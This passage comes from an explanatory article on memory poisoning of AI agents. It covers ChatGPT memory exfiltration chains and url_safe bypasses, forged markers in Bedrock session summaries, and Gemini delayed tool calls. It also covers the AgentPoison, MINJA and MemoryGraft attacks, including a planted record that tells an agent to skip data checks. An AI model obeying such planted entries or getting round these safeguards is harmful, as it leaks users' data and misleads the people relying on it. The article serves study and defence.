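# Persistent memory injection and the redirection of offensive AI agents

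## How an agent's memory works and how a planted entry takes effect

Persistent memory injection, also called memory poisoning, is an attack on AI systems that keep notes from one task to the next. An outsider gets text into those notes, usually by leaving it somewhere the system will read, and the text then influences the system's work days or weeks later. Most of the published work concerns assistants that handle email, code or shopping for ordinary users, but agents built for hacking now have the same kind of memory.

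### Agents, harnesses and the context window

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that works toward a goal by calling tools (a web browser, a command line, an email account) and reading their results in a loop. Ordinary software, usually called the harness, runs that loop. Anthropic's engineering post *Scaling Managed Agents* defines the harness as the loop that calls the model and routes its tool calls to the right infrastructure. In practice, the harness also supplies the instructions, the list of tools and any memory the agent has.

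A model can draw on its weights and its context window. The weights are set during training and hold general knowledge. Everything else has to be in the context window, which is the text the model can read at that moment, including instructions, the user's request, tool results, and its own earlier replies. Anthropic's tutorial *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* puts the limit for the company's flagship models at up to a million tokens (word fragments), or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. An agent that reads logs and web pages all day can still fill that. When the session ends, the context window is discarded. The session doesn't change the weights, so the next one starts with the same model and a fresh window.

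An agent's harness saves some text outside the model and later puts part of it back into the context window. Persistent memory is anything an agent stores in one session and can read in a later one, and a memory entry is one stored item. A retrieved entry appears in the window as more text, alongside the user's request.

### Four kinds of persistent memory

The simplest kind of memory is a file that the harness loads at the start of every session. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has instruction files written by a person and notes the agent writes for itself. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the agent's index of notes, whichever comes first, into every conversation. Longer notes stay on disk until the agent opens them. The agent chooses what to save, and the files remain until a person or the agent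 edits or deletes them. OpenClaw, a personal assistant that runs continuously, keeps a similar folder of text files. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, point out that this design creates a feedback loop, because the files shape what the agent does and the agent may rewrite them as it works.

An agent can use a retrieval store when its memory is too large to load whole. The software converts each entry into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts that have similar meanings. It does the same with each new request, then adds the few closest entries to the model's input. Similarity doesn't show who wrote an entry, and *The Price of Safety* (2026) notes that retrieval never checks whether an entry can be trusted, so a convincing fake can rank as high as a genuine one.

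When the context window nears its limit or a session closes, many harnesses automatically have the model summarize what happened and keep the summary, a step known as compaction. Some agents save the summary to long-term memory without being asked. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that the prompts for these summaries typically give the model no rule for separating the user's words from those of a web page it read.

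Finally, an agent can save cases, which record how earlier tasks went, or skills, which are reusable procedures distilled from those tasks. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, classifies both as experiential memory, separate from factual memory, which holds preferences and states of the world. Dash and colleagues consider procedures a more consequential target than facts, because an agent follows a stored procedure step by step but uses a stored fact only to inform its reasoning.

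### From prompt injection to memory injection

Suppose a recruiter uses a language model to score CVs, and one candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the application. The model may well do so. This example comes from David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. It illustrates indirect prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads. The attack works because the model receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Current language models do not enforce the boundary between commands and data that database software can, and David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this.

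The damage in that case ends with the session. If the recruiter's system had a memory, the hidden text could be worded as a house rule that graduates of a certain college go straight to interview. A system that saved the rule would also apply it to next month's applicants, even though none of them tampered with anything. Memory injection means getting an agent's persistent memory to store an entry chosen by an outsider. The 2024 demonstrations against ChatGPT's memory were of this type. An ordinary injection has to be in the context window every time it works, while a memory injection needs only one successful write. *From Storage to Steering* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this "write-once, read-many", a phrase borrowed from data storage.

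The hostile text doesn't need to include an instruction to save anything. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) treats any observable context that can influence what the agent decides to store as part of the attack surface. For an agent that takes notes on its own initiative, that includes nearly everything it reads.

### The four stages

For a planted entry to take effect, the agent must write it to memory, the entry must stay there, the harness or the agent must recall it during a later task, and the agent must then act on it. Many papers treat storage as part of either writing or recall, and so count three stages instead of four.

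Whether an assistant stores a planted memory depends heavily on the model. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) hid text in documents to make assistants store fabricated memories about their users. GPT-5.5 stored them up to 99.8 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored them in only 15 of 200 cases aimed at changing how the assistant uses its tools.

The entry then lies dormant. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), the memory system may summarise it, delete it in favour of something newer, or merge it with another entry. These changes can destroy a planted entry, but they can also help the attacker. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) describes how memory products rewrite a hedged remark as a settled fact and drop its source, after which the agent follows the confident version.

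Recall can fail even when the planted text is stored in full. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, inspected a banking task on Graphiti, a memory system that stores whole episodes but answers queries with short facts drawn from them. The facts it returned omitted the planted text, although the stored episode contained it word for word.

Write W, K, R and A for writing, keeping, recall and action. The chance that a planted entry affects a given later task is then

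$$P(\text{effect}) = P(W)\times P(K\mid W)\times P(R\mid W,K)\times P(A\mid W,K,R)$$

The bar means "given that". Each factor is the chance that an entry passes one stage, given that it passed the earlier ones. If any factor is zero, the product is zero.

The conditions matter because each stage works on what the previous one produced. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, measured this across four published attacks and four memory systems. When they put the attack text straight into the store, later queries retrieved it 93.1 percent of the time. When the memory system wrote its own version first, as it would in real use, retrieval fell to 77.9 percent. Rewording the text so that later queries would find it also made the system less likely to store it in the first place, cutting that rate from 59.4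 to 47.3 percent. Multiplying stage rates from separate experiments will therefore probably give the wrong overall success rate.

Yang and colleagues give the clearest view of the whole chain. They tested one model, GPT-5.6-Luna, with five memory systems on 93 sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. They added hostile text to a single tool result in the first session and did not intervene again. The results below are for text that they had not tuned to the memory system.

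| Memory system | Runs that stored the entry | Later tasks that recalled it | Recalls that led to action | Later tasks affected | Runs with any effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 38.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 24.7% |

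Judged by storage alone, Graphiti looks as exposed as A-MEM. Its later tasks went wrong about a third as often. (The recall column covers every later task, including those in runs where storage failed, so it already contains the first three stages. Recall times action gives the effect; multiplying by storage as well would count storage twice.)

These runs began with an empty memory, which favors the attacker. Yang and colleagues also tested longer sequences that mixed all four kinds of task, with and without about 48 harmless conversations already in memory. Four of the five systems still stored the entry more than 95 percent of the time, but the agent could now recall other memories instead. On Letta, recall of the entry dropped from 55.7 percent of later tasks to 7.9 percent, and the entry had no effect. On Memora, the entry affected only 5.3 percent of later tasks, yet 45.2 percent of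 runs went wrong at least once. A small chance per task adds up over many tasks, so it matters whether a published figure refers to one task or to a whole history.

"Attack success rate" is easy to misread because papers define it differently. For Dash and colleagues, it is the share of attempts that end with the entry in memory. For Yang and colleagues, it is the share in which the agent obeys the hostile text in the same session where it reads it. Xu and colleagues count only later tasks that go wrong after they have cleared the conversation history, so that only memory can be responsible. Dash and colleagues also report a "retrieval success rate", measured on the agents OpenClaw and Hermes, which is the share of stored entries that change a later response.

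How often a recalled entry leads to action also varies between experiments. Xu and colleagues planted standing preferences for a risky tool over a safe equivalent, and the agents picked the risky one in 97 to 100 percent of later tasks, compared with none when the memories were harmless. In the table above, fewer than a quarter of recalls led to action. The difference probably depends on how relevant the entry is to the task. A stored preference about tools applies directly when the agent has to choose between tools, and Yang and colleagues found that entries recalled during an unrelated kind of task had much less influence.

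### Planted instructions and planted facts

The recruiter's house rule is a planted instruction. An outsider can also plant a false fact and let the agent's own reasoning lead it to the action. Zang and colleagues describe a documentation page that falsely states that a certain server is the official mirror for a software package. An agent saves this as an installation note. Weeks later, when somebody asks it to install the package, it recommends the attacker's server, which is a sensible choice given its notes.

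Many filters look for the marks of a command, so they can miss a planted entry that only states a false belief. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports that a detector gave hostile instructions scores of 0.96 to 0.99, even after a model had paraphrased them. Without the instructions, the false belief scored between 0.02 and 0.09 in four cases out of five. The detector also flagged all 24 legitimate standing instructions in one test, including a user's request to confirm the total before ordering, because it was responding to the imperative mood, which honest users need as well. An adjustment reduced the false alarms to 4 of 24 but did not help it detect the false beliefs.

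Dash and colleagues found a similar gap with other tools. PromptArmor, the best of the four detectors, caught 84 percent of attacks that carried visible signs such as commands or heavy repetition. It caught 42.5 percent of attacks without such signs, which included plausible false facts, invented records of past successes and booby-trapped procedures. A filter would need information about which server is real to catch the false mirror, because the note's wording does not reveal it.

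False facts can fail at the last stage, though. In *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (2026), false information in memory changed 82 of 1,064 answers to multiple-choice questions, about 8 percent. The small model Phi3-14b changed about a third of its cybersecurity answers, while GPT-5.4-Mini changed none. A capable model could often answer these questions from training, so the false information conflicted with what it had already learned. A false note about which server holds a private company's backups would not meet this conflict, because no training data covers it.

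Some intruders now use AI agents to explore private networks. An offensive agent, one that its operator uses to break into computer systems, reads directory listings, configuration files and server responses throughout an operation. If its harness keeps notes for the next operation, some of what it reads may end up in them. The defender decides what is on the network for the agent to read, but not what the agent stores. The agent would also recall and act on a stored entry later, out of the defender's sight and perhaps on somebody else's network. Could a defender still plant entries this way and change what the agent does next?

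## ChatGPT's memory in 2024 and later attacks on assistants

The best-documented early demonstrations of memory injection are Johann Rehberger's 2024 attacks on ChatGPT. Rehberger is a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red. He targeted an ordinary chatbot, not a hacking agent, but his attacks show how little an outsider needs in order to write to a memory, and which part of the attack OpenAI chose to fix.

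OpenAI launched ChatGPT's memory feature in April 2024, according to *Dreaming*, its later post on how the feature developed. ChatGPT kept short notes about the user, called saved memories. The model wrote a note by calling a tool, and the harness added the saved notes to the instructions at the start of each new chat. The feature was on by default. OpenAI warned in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* that deleting a chat did not delete the memories saved from it.

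Users could ask ChatGPT to remember something, but *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) found that the system had created 96 percent of 2,050 memories from 80 real users unprompted. A memory that the user never asked for would therefore not look odd in the user's list of memories.

### False memories

Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* reports Rehberger's May 2024 tests of three ways to get a stranger's text into a chat. The first was a Google document that the user mentioned in conversation. ChatGPT saved each bullet point as a separate memory, and a new chat recalled them. Rehberger could add dozens of false memories at once or delete all the real ones. An uploaded image also worked.

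Injecting memories through web pages was harder. ChatGPT fetched Rehberger's page but did not call the memory tool. He first suspected a hard rule against using tools after browsing, but further tests ruled that out. The resistance seemed to come from a language model's judgment, and he could sometimes get past it by changing the request. Pairing the memory request with a request for a picture worked two or three times. He also made the request depend on something the user would type later, a method he called flaky.

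OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability, in effect treating a false memory like a wrong answer. Rehberger objected that a stranger's document had changed data in the user's profile, and that the change would affect every future conversation. His argument is stronger, because protecting stored data from unauthorized changes is a basic aim of computer security, whether or not a language model makes the change.

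### Image addresses and the url_safe check

A false memory can mislead the user, but to steal data, the attacker also needs a way to get it out. Rehberger had reported one such method to OpenAI in April 2023.

ChatGPT's replies can include images from the web. To display one, the user's app requests it from the server named in the image's address. The address can have extra text on the end, which the server can log. If hidden instructions make the model write an image address that points to an attacker's server and contains part of the conversation, the app sends that part to the attacker when it tries to load the image. The user doesn't have to click anything, and the image can be invisible.

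In December 2023 OpenAI added a check called url_safe. Before showing an image, the ChatGPT app sent the image's address to an OpenAI server and didn't load the image if the server marked the address unsafe. OpenAI did not explain how the server decided. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* reports that the check failed to block some leaks from the start. Rehberger made a separate address for each of the 26 letters and ten digits, and nine of the 36 passed, enough to send out the word "hi" one letter at a time.

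The larger weakness was that each app had to request the check from OpenAI's server. An app without the code to do this loaded images from any address it received. The web version of ChatGPT had the code, but the iPhone app lacked it, as did the macOS and Android apps that OpenAI released later, in 2024. Checking addresses on the server before sending the reply would have protected every app. Rehberger guessed that OpenAI had the apps start the check so that replies could still appear word by word.

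### The chain of June 2024

The image leak originally ended with the chat. In June 2024 Rehberger sent OpenAI a demonstration that combined it with memory, using the macOS app. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* sets out the chain:

1. The user asks ChatGPT to look at an untrusted web page or document.
2. Hidden text there gets ChatGPT to call its memory tool.
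3. The tool stores a standing instruction to send the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies to the attacker through image addresses.
4. The harness loads that instruction into every new chat.
5. The app requests each image without consulting url_safe, and the attacker's server logs the conversation.

Recall was close to automatic because the harness loaded saved memories whatever the user was asking about. Even if the user started a new chat on a different subject, the leak would continue until somebody deleted the memory.

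Rehberger's original text stopped working in July, but he found a replacement. OpenAI fixed the leak in September, in version 1.2024.247 of the macOS app. Rehberger presented the attack on September 20 at BSides Vancouver Island, a security conference. OpenAI had closed the May report but fixed the problem described in the June one. The obvious difference is that the attack in the June report let data escape.

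The fix blocked only the route for sending data out. Embrace The Red made clear at the time that a website or document could still store arbitrary memories. The fix protects users who mainly worry about privacy, but it does much less against someone who wants to change the information an agent relies on or how it acts, because that person doesn't need any data back. A defender hoping to mislead an intruder's agent would be one example.

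### Entries that fetch new instructions

An ordinary planted entry is fixed once the agent has stored it, so the attacker must decide in advance what it should do. Embrace The Red's *AI Domination* describes how Rehberger removed this limit in work he presented at Black Hat Europe. His entry made ChatGPT open a web page at the start of each new conversation and follow the instructions there. He could then change ChatGPT's behavior by editing the page, without changing ChatGPT's memory again.

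By then url_safe also stopped ChatGPT from browsing to arbitrary sites, so Rehberger put his instructions on GitHub, a code-hosting site that the check accepted. ChatGPT also kept copies of pages it had already opened and would have reread the old instructions, so the memory entry included a counter. ChatGPT updated the counter in its memory so that it opened a new page each time.

In the demonstration, one instruction changed the user's name in memory and another made ChatGPT generate an image from the false memories it had accumulated. Rehberger had built a small version, for chatbots, of command and control, the arrangement in which attackers control many hacked computers from one server. It was a proof of concept, and he did not claim that anyone was running such a system in practice.

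Rehberger could not see GitHub's server logs, so he needed another approved domain to get data out. He found one belonging to a Microsoft cloud storage service, where customers can read the logs for their own accounts. The September fix had brought url_safe to the apps that lacked it, but url_safe itself still had flaws. He reported all this to OpenAI in early October 2024. He advised asking users before saving a memory and stopping automatic tool calls once a chat contained untrusted text.

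### Ways around the guards on memory

By this time vendors were trying to keep untrusted text away from the memory tool. ChatGPT, for instance, passed web browsing to a second model, SearchGPT, which had no access to the user's memories. *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, by the security company Tenable, describes a way around this separation. Tenable's researchers got SearchGPT to include instructions in the text it returned, and ChatGPT followed them. An attacker could have planted the text that made SearchGPT do this in the comments under a popular article. Tenable first contacted OpenAI in December 2024, and OpenAI had not deployed a fix when Tenable published.

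Google's assistant, Gemini, generally refused to call sensitive tools while it was processing untrusted content. Rehberger got past this by delaying the call. In Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, a user asks Gemini to summarize a document about Albert Einstein. Hidden text makes Gemini end its summary with an instruction to save certain facts if the user gives an ordinary reply such as "yes", followed by an offer to say more about Einstein. When the user accepts the offer, Gemini treats the reply as the user's request to save the facts. Its memory then records that the user is 102 years old and believes the earth is flat.

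This attack works only if the user continues the same chat, and the user may notice it because the condition is visible in the summary and Gemini displays a notice when it saves something. Google rated the problem as low in likelihood and impact. Rehberger replied that the effect on an individual user could still be serious. The delay technique was already more than a year old. Techzine reports that after an earlier use of it to steal data, Google restricted how Gemini displayed links but did not address the technique itself. OpenAI had made a similar choice in September 2024.

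A year later, OpenAI had two rules for memory. Once a chat had used Connectors, which link ChatGPT to services such as Gmail, it could not use memory. ChatGPT would also refuse to open an attacker's web addresses if they came from memory. *ZombieAgent*, from the security company Radware, describes how Radware's Zvika Babo got around both rules.

The first rule worked in only one direction, so a chat could read memory and then use a Connector. In Babo's attack, the victim shared a file with ChatGPT that planted two standing instructions in memory. One was to read a particular email from the attacker whenever the user sent a message, and to follow the instructions in it. The other was to save any sensitive information the user mentioned. The web addresses were in the email rather than in memory, which only pointed ChatGPT to the email, as Rehberger's entry had pointed it to GitHub.

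OpenAI had also stopped ChatGPT from adding data to a web address. Babo got around this by supplying a complete address for every letter and digit, and ChatGPT opened them in the order that spelled out the stolen text. Rehberger had used a crude form of this method against url_safe in 2023. In Radware's main version, the requests came from OpenAI's servers, so there was no traffic to block on the user's own computer.

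Radware also altered a user's stored medical history, after which ChatGPT gave misleading medical advice. This attack could do harm without sending any data to the attacker. Radware reported its findings on September 26, 2025, and three days later recorded a 100 percent success rate for an improved version, though it does not give the number of attempts. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on December 16. Radware's account does not describe the fix or show whether a shared file can still write to memory.

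### Planting an entry through a session summary

In the attacks on ChatGPT and Gemini, the assistant had to call a memory tool during the conversation. Many harnesses don't need that call because they summarize each session automatically. Royce Lu and Jay Chen of Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attacked such a summary in October 2025. Their report, *When AI Remembers Too Much*, uses Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service that companies use to build their own agents.

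When a Bedrock session ends, a model summarizes it. The service can keep summaries for up to 365 days and adds them to the agent's instructions in later sessions. Lu and Chen built a travel assistant with Amazon's Nova Premier model and left the standard prompts unchanged. In their scenario, an attacker persuades a user to give the assistant a link to a national parks guide that has hidden text below the visible part.

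The assistant answered the user's question normally. The hidden text was unrelated to the question and targeted the model that would summarize the session afterwards. That model received the whole conversation, including the web page, between markers showing where the conversation began and ended. The page contained forged copies of those markers, so part of the attacker's text seemed to lie outside the conversation, among the summarizer's own instructions. The standard prompt also told the summarizer never to forget any detail, which probably helped the attack. The finished summary listed the attacker's instructions under an invented topic, alongside the user's real goals.

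Several days later in the scenario, the user came back to book a flight. The harness put the summary into the system instructions, the part of the input that models tend to weigh most heavily. The assistant booked the flight, but it also sent the booking details to the attacker's server by including them in a web address that it opened with its page-reading tool. The user saw only a confirmation. Text from a stranger's web page had become part of the agent's own instructions, although the agent had never chosen to remember it.

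Unit 42 showed that the attack could work but did not measure how often. It also ran the test without Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's optional filter for hostile prompts. Amazon told the researchers that the filter protects effectively, and Unit 42 accepts that the filter and a standard screening step can stop this attack. Neither company gives a detection rate for reworded versions of it.

The result is still relevant to hacking agents, because any agent that summarizes its sessions passes what it has read to a summarizer. The intruder's harness would need its own filter, and the network's defender could not know whether it had one.

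### Companies that plant recommendations

Security researchers staged all of these attacks. Microsoft (2026) found ordinary businesses trying something similar for marketing. In 60 days of reviewing links in email traffic, its researchers identified 50 different prompts from 31 companies meant to influence the memory of AI assistants. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one was a security vendor.

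Most of the prompts were behind a button labeled "Summarize with AI". Clicking it opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts also included whole paragraphs of advertising copy for the assistant to remember. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including a software package that generates the buttons. Promoters advertise the tools as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

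When the user clicks the link, the text arrives as the user's own message, so a guard that separates the user's words from web content doesn't catch it. Rehberger and Babo, by contrast, had to work around such a guard.

Microsoft counted attempts and doesn't report how many succeeded in storing a memory. It says that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that after adding protections to its own assistant, Copilot, it could no longer reproduce several reported behaviors. The sample came from email, so it can't show how common the buttons are on the web. The finding does establish that legitimate companies now think a place in an assistant's memory is worth pursuing, and that the tools are free.

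### ChatGPT's protections in late 2026

OpenAI's most developed protection is still the one that stops data from leaving. *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a stricter successor to the original check. A crawler with no access to anyone's conversations builds an index of public web addresses, and ChatGPT loads an address automatically only if that exact address is in the index. If an attacker has just had the model assemble an address from private data, it almost certainly won't be in the index, so ChatGPT looks for another source or asks the user first. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* adds that the warning can show the user the information that is about to be sent.

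Rehberger considers this a significant improvement. But Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* points out that an attacker can still extract data one character at a time. An attacker with a large website probably already has 36 pages in the index and could assign one to each letter and digit. Rehberger suggests stopping an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, which would make the extraction much slower.

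Users who want more protection can turn on Lockdown Mode. OpenAI introduced it for organizations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). It limits web browsing to stored copies of pages and switches off several features that contact outside servers. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* states that the setting does not change how memory works. Hidden instructions in an uploaded file can also still affect ChatGPT's answers.

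OpenAI has also changed how ChatGPT writes memories, but to make memory more useful. Since June 2026, ChatGPT has relied mainly on a background process, which OpenAI calls dreaming, that reads past chats and keeps an up-to-date picture of the user. An early version had supplemented saved memories since April 2025. Depending on the user's plan and region, memory can also draw on stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. In 2024, Rehberger could advise users to watch for the words "Memory updated" above a reply, but users have less to notice when a background process updates memory after the chat.

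Users can instead check ChatGPT's memory afterwards. One page summarizes it, and ChatGPT sometimes lists the chats, files or emails that shaped a reply below that reply. OpenAI cautions that neither the summary nor the list is complete. To remove a detail permanently, a user may have to delete the saved memory, the chat it came from and any file that mentions it. The strongest protection against a planted memory is a temporary chat, which can't create or update memories. But the user has to start one before opening the suspicious document, and saving the chat later turns it into a normal one.

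OpenAI's help page on memory does not mention any check on whether a remembered detail came from the user or from something ChatGPT read.

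## AgentPoison, MINJA and MemoryGraft: planted records in retrieval-based agents

Planted memories were easily recalled in the ChatGPT attacks because the harness loaded saved memories into every new chat. An agent with a retrieval store loads only the few records closest to its current task, so a planted record has to outrank genuine ones to have any effect.

Researchers published three well-known attacks on this kind of memory in 2024 and 2025. AgentPoison writes records directly into the memory store. MINJA sends the agent requests, as any user could, that lead it to write the records itself. MemoryGraft needs only a document that the agent reads. It is the closest of the three to what a network's defender could do, because a defender can't open an intruding agent's memory or give it tasks.

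### Similarity search

The lists of numbers that a retrieval store compares are called embeddings, and a neural network called an embedding model produces them. Treated as coordinates, the numbers make each text a point in an embedding space. Stores usually measure closeness by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings. For a new task $q$ and a stored task $k$, with embeddings $E(q)$ and $E(k)$, it is

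$$\text{sim}(q,k)=\frac{E(q)\cdot E(k)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(k)\rVert}$$

A score of 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction, and unrelated texts score much lower.

The agents that these attacks target typically store each record as a past task and the way the agent handled it. The harness compares the new task with the past tasks, picks the $K$ closest records, and shows the model both parts of each as a worked example. If the comparison covers only the tasks, a harmful solution doesn't lower a record's rank, so an attacker can attach one to a task that looks normal.

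Suppose a company's maintenance agent is asked to restore the payroll database, and its harness retrieves three records. An attacker has planted a record of a database restore that uses the wrong backup server. The similarity scores in this example are invented.

| Past task in the record | Similarity to the new task | Rank in a new store | Rank after two payroll restores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restored the payroll database in March | 0.93 | not yet stored | 1 |
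| Restored the payroll database in June | 0.91 | not yet stored | 2 |
| Restored the sales database | 0.80 | 1 | 3 |
| **Planted:** restored a database from the wrong server | 0.76 | 2 | 4 |
| Backed up the payroll database | 0.72 | 3 | 5 |
| Renewed a web certificate | 0.21 | 4 | 6 |

In the new store, the planted record ranks second, so it is among the three records the agent retrieves. After the agent has restored the payroll database twice, the planted record drops to fourth and is no longer retrieved, although its score hasn't changed. Ten thousand more certificate renewals wouldn't affect its rank, because they would all score around 0.21. If the agent retrieved four records instead of three, it would see the planted one again.

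In general, the harness retrieves a planted record with similarity $s_p$ if fewer than $K$ other records have a higher similarity $s_i$:

$$\#\{i : s_i > s_p\} < K$$

An attacker can therefore raise the planted record's score or lower the scores of its competitors. AgentPoison does both.

### AgentPoison

AgentPoison is a backdoor attack, in which the agent behaves normally until a request contains a particular phrase, the trigger. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) planted records that each paired a harmful action with an ordinary task containing the trigger. For a self-driving agent, the action was a sudden stop.

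The trigger has to move any request that contains it into a part of the embedding space that ordinary requests don't occupy. In the payroll example, a good trigger might cut the genuine records' scores to about 0.5, while a planted record containing the same trigger scored 0.94. To find such a phrase $x$, Chen and colleagues minimized the sum of two terms:

$$\min_x \; L_{\text{uni}}(x)+\lambda\, L_{\text{cpt}}(x)$$

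The uniqueness term, $L_{\text{uni}}$, is the negative of the average distance between requests containing the trigger and the centers of the clusters that ordinary requests form, so minimizing it pushes the triggered requests away from those clusters. The compactness term, $L_{\text{cpt}}$, is the average distance between the triggered requests and their own center, so minimizing it pulls them together. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

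The search starts with a phrase related to the agent's job. It repeatedly swaps one word fragment for another and keeps the versions that lower the sum, if the phrase still reads fairly naturally and makes the harmful action likely. The attack doesn't retrain the language model or the embedding model.

Removing either term weakened the attack. With the full method, one version of the driving agent retrieved only planted records for 80.0 percent of triggered requests. That fell to 57.4 percent without the uniqueness term and 63.0 percent without the compactness term. For a question-answering agent, the rate fell further, from 65.5 percent to 25.5 and 38.6 percent, respectively.

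Chen and colleagues tested three agents. They added 20 planted records to the driving agent's roughly 23,000 past experiences (0.09 percent) and four to the question-answering agent's 10,000 Wikipedia passages (0.04 percent). The third agent, EHRAgent, answers questions about health records, and they added two planted records to its 700 experiences. That is about 0.3 percent, although the paper's abstract gives the share as under 0.1 percent. EHRAgent normally starts with only four experiences, but Chen and colleagues expanded its memory because almost every attack they tried worked on the smaller memory.

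On average, 81.2 percent of triggered requests retrieved only planted records, and 62.6 percent led to the final effect, such as a collision. The average attack success rate in the abstract, above 80 percent, matches the retrieval figure but not the figure for the final effect. Accuracy on requests without the trigger fell by less than one percentage point.

Even 62.6 percent may be too high. In one setup of the question-answering agent, the agent retrieved records planted by an older attack, BadChain, 1.2 percent of the time and never produced the target action after retrieving them. BadChain still scored 45.1 percent for the final effect. The agent got about half of its questions wrong without any attack, so the measure probably counted some of its ordinary mistakes as successful attacks.

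AgentPoison also assumes that the attacker can write to the store and that the trigger will appear in a later request. The method uses the embedding model's internals to tune triggers, although triggers tuned on one model often worked on others, including a closed one from OpenAI. Chen and colleagues argue that write access is realistic when an agent relies on an outside retrieval service or on a source that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. Public write-ups of hacking techniques, which security agents read, raise a similar problem. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) presents a newer attack and describes direct insertion as a stronger assumption than that attack needs.

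These results are dated, because the agents ran on GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 and their memory stores kept planted records word for word, which many newer memory systems don't do. The original attack is also impractical for redirecting an intruder, because a defender who could write to the intruder's memory would already have broken into the intruder's systems.

### MINJA

MINJA, short for "memory injection attack", plants records without write access to the agent's memory. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who can only send requests and read the replies, like any other user. They also assume that all users share one memory, as hospital staff might if they used the same records agent.

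Suppose the attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker asks a normal question about patient A and adds some text claiming that A's data is now stored under B. Dong and colleagues call this added text an indication prompt.
2. The agent accepts the claim. Its reasoning begins by stating that A's data is under B, and it then looks up B. The opening statement is a bridging step, because it connects a question about one patient to an answer about another. The harness stores the question and the reasoning together.
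3. The attacker repeats the question with a little less of the added text each time. The agent retrieves its own earlier records as examples, so it needs less prompting to reason the same way.
4. Eventually the attacker asks the question with no added text, and the agent still looks up B. The harness now stores a record with an ordinary question and bad reasoning.
5. Later, another user asks about patient A. The harness retrieves the bad records, and the agent copies their reasoning.

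The gradual shortening is meant to make the bad records easier to retrieve. The harness ranks records by how closely their questions match the new one, and a question with several odd sentences attached would match a doctor's plain question less well. The process also leaves a bad record in the store after each successful round, so more of them can appear among the examples.

Dong and colleagues tested three agents running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o: a shopping agent, an agent that answered exam questions, and EHRAgent, which they tested on two hospital databases. For each pair of patients, drugs, products or exam terms, they mixed 10 or 15 attack questions with 30 or 50 harmless requests from other users. The agents produced the bad reasoning for 98.2 percent of the attack questions (the injection rate) and for 76.8 percent of later questions that mentioned the targeted item (the attack success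 rate).

Injection averaged above 95 percent in every setup, but attack success varied much more, from 57.0 percent for swapping patients in the MIMIC-III hospital database to 98.9 percent for steering the GPT-4o shopping agent to a different product. Injection is easier because the attacker guides the agent and chooses every question, whereas attack success depends on other users' questions, which are less similar to the stored ones.

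A filter can catch the attack if its instructions describe what to look for. When Dong and colleagues told GPT-4o to flag requests suggesting that one patient's data was under another's name, it caught 131 of 135 attack questions on MIMIC-III. The same instruction caught none of the attacks on the shopping agent. A general instruction to flag anything risky caught 53 of the 135 shopping attacks, but on MIMIC-III it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless requests.

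Separate memories for each user would stop the basic MINJA attack, unless the attacker took over the victim's account. An offensive agent takes its tasks from its operator, so a defender couldn't use the published attack against one. A defender might still be able to use part of the mechanism, in which the agent reads a plausible false claim, reasons from it, and saves the reasoning as its own work. The only text from the attacker in the resulting record is an ordinary question.

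### MemoryGraft

*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) targets agents that save a record whenever a task goes well and look up similar successes later. Such agents tend to copy whatever worked before, which the paper calls the "semantic imitation heuristic". The attack adds records of successes that never happened, and it needs neither a trigger nor a series of requests. One of these records describes a fast way to check a data file, which is to skip the checks and mark the file as passed.

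MemoryGraft plants false records of success at everyday jobs, which an agent can retrieve and act on whenever it gets a similar request. AgentPoison takes effect only when a request contains its trigger, and MINJA only when a question is about a particular patient or product.

Srivastava and He tested DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent from the open-source framework MetaGPT, running on GPT-4o. The attacker supplied a documentation file that contained code. When the agent read the file, it ran the code. This created a memory store with 100 sound records and 10 unsafe ones tagged as validated and safe.

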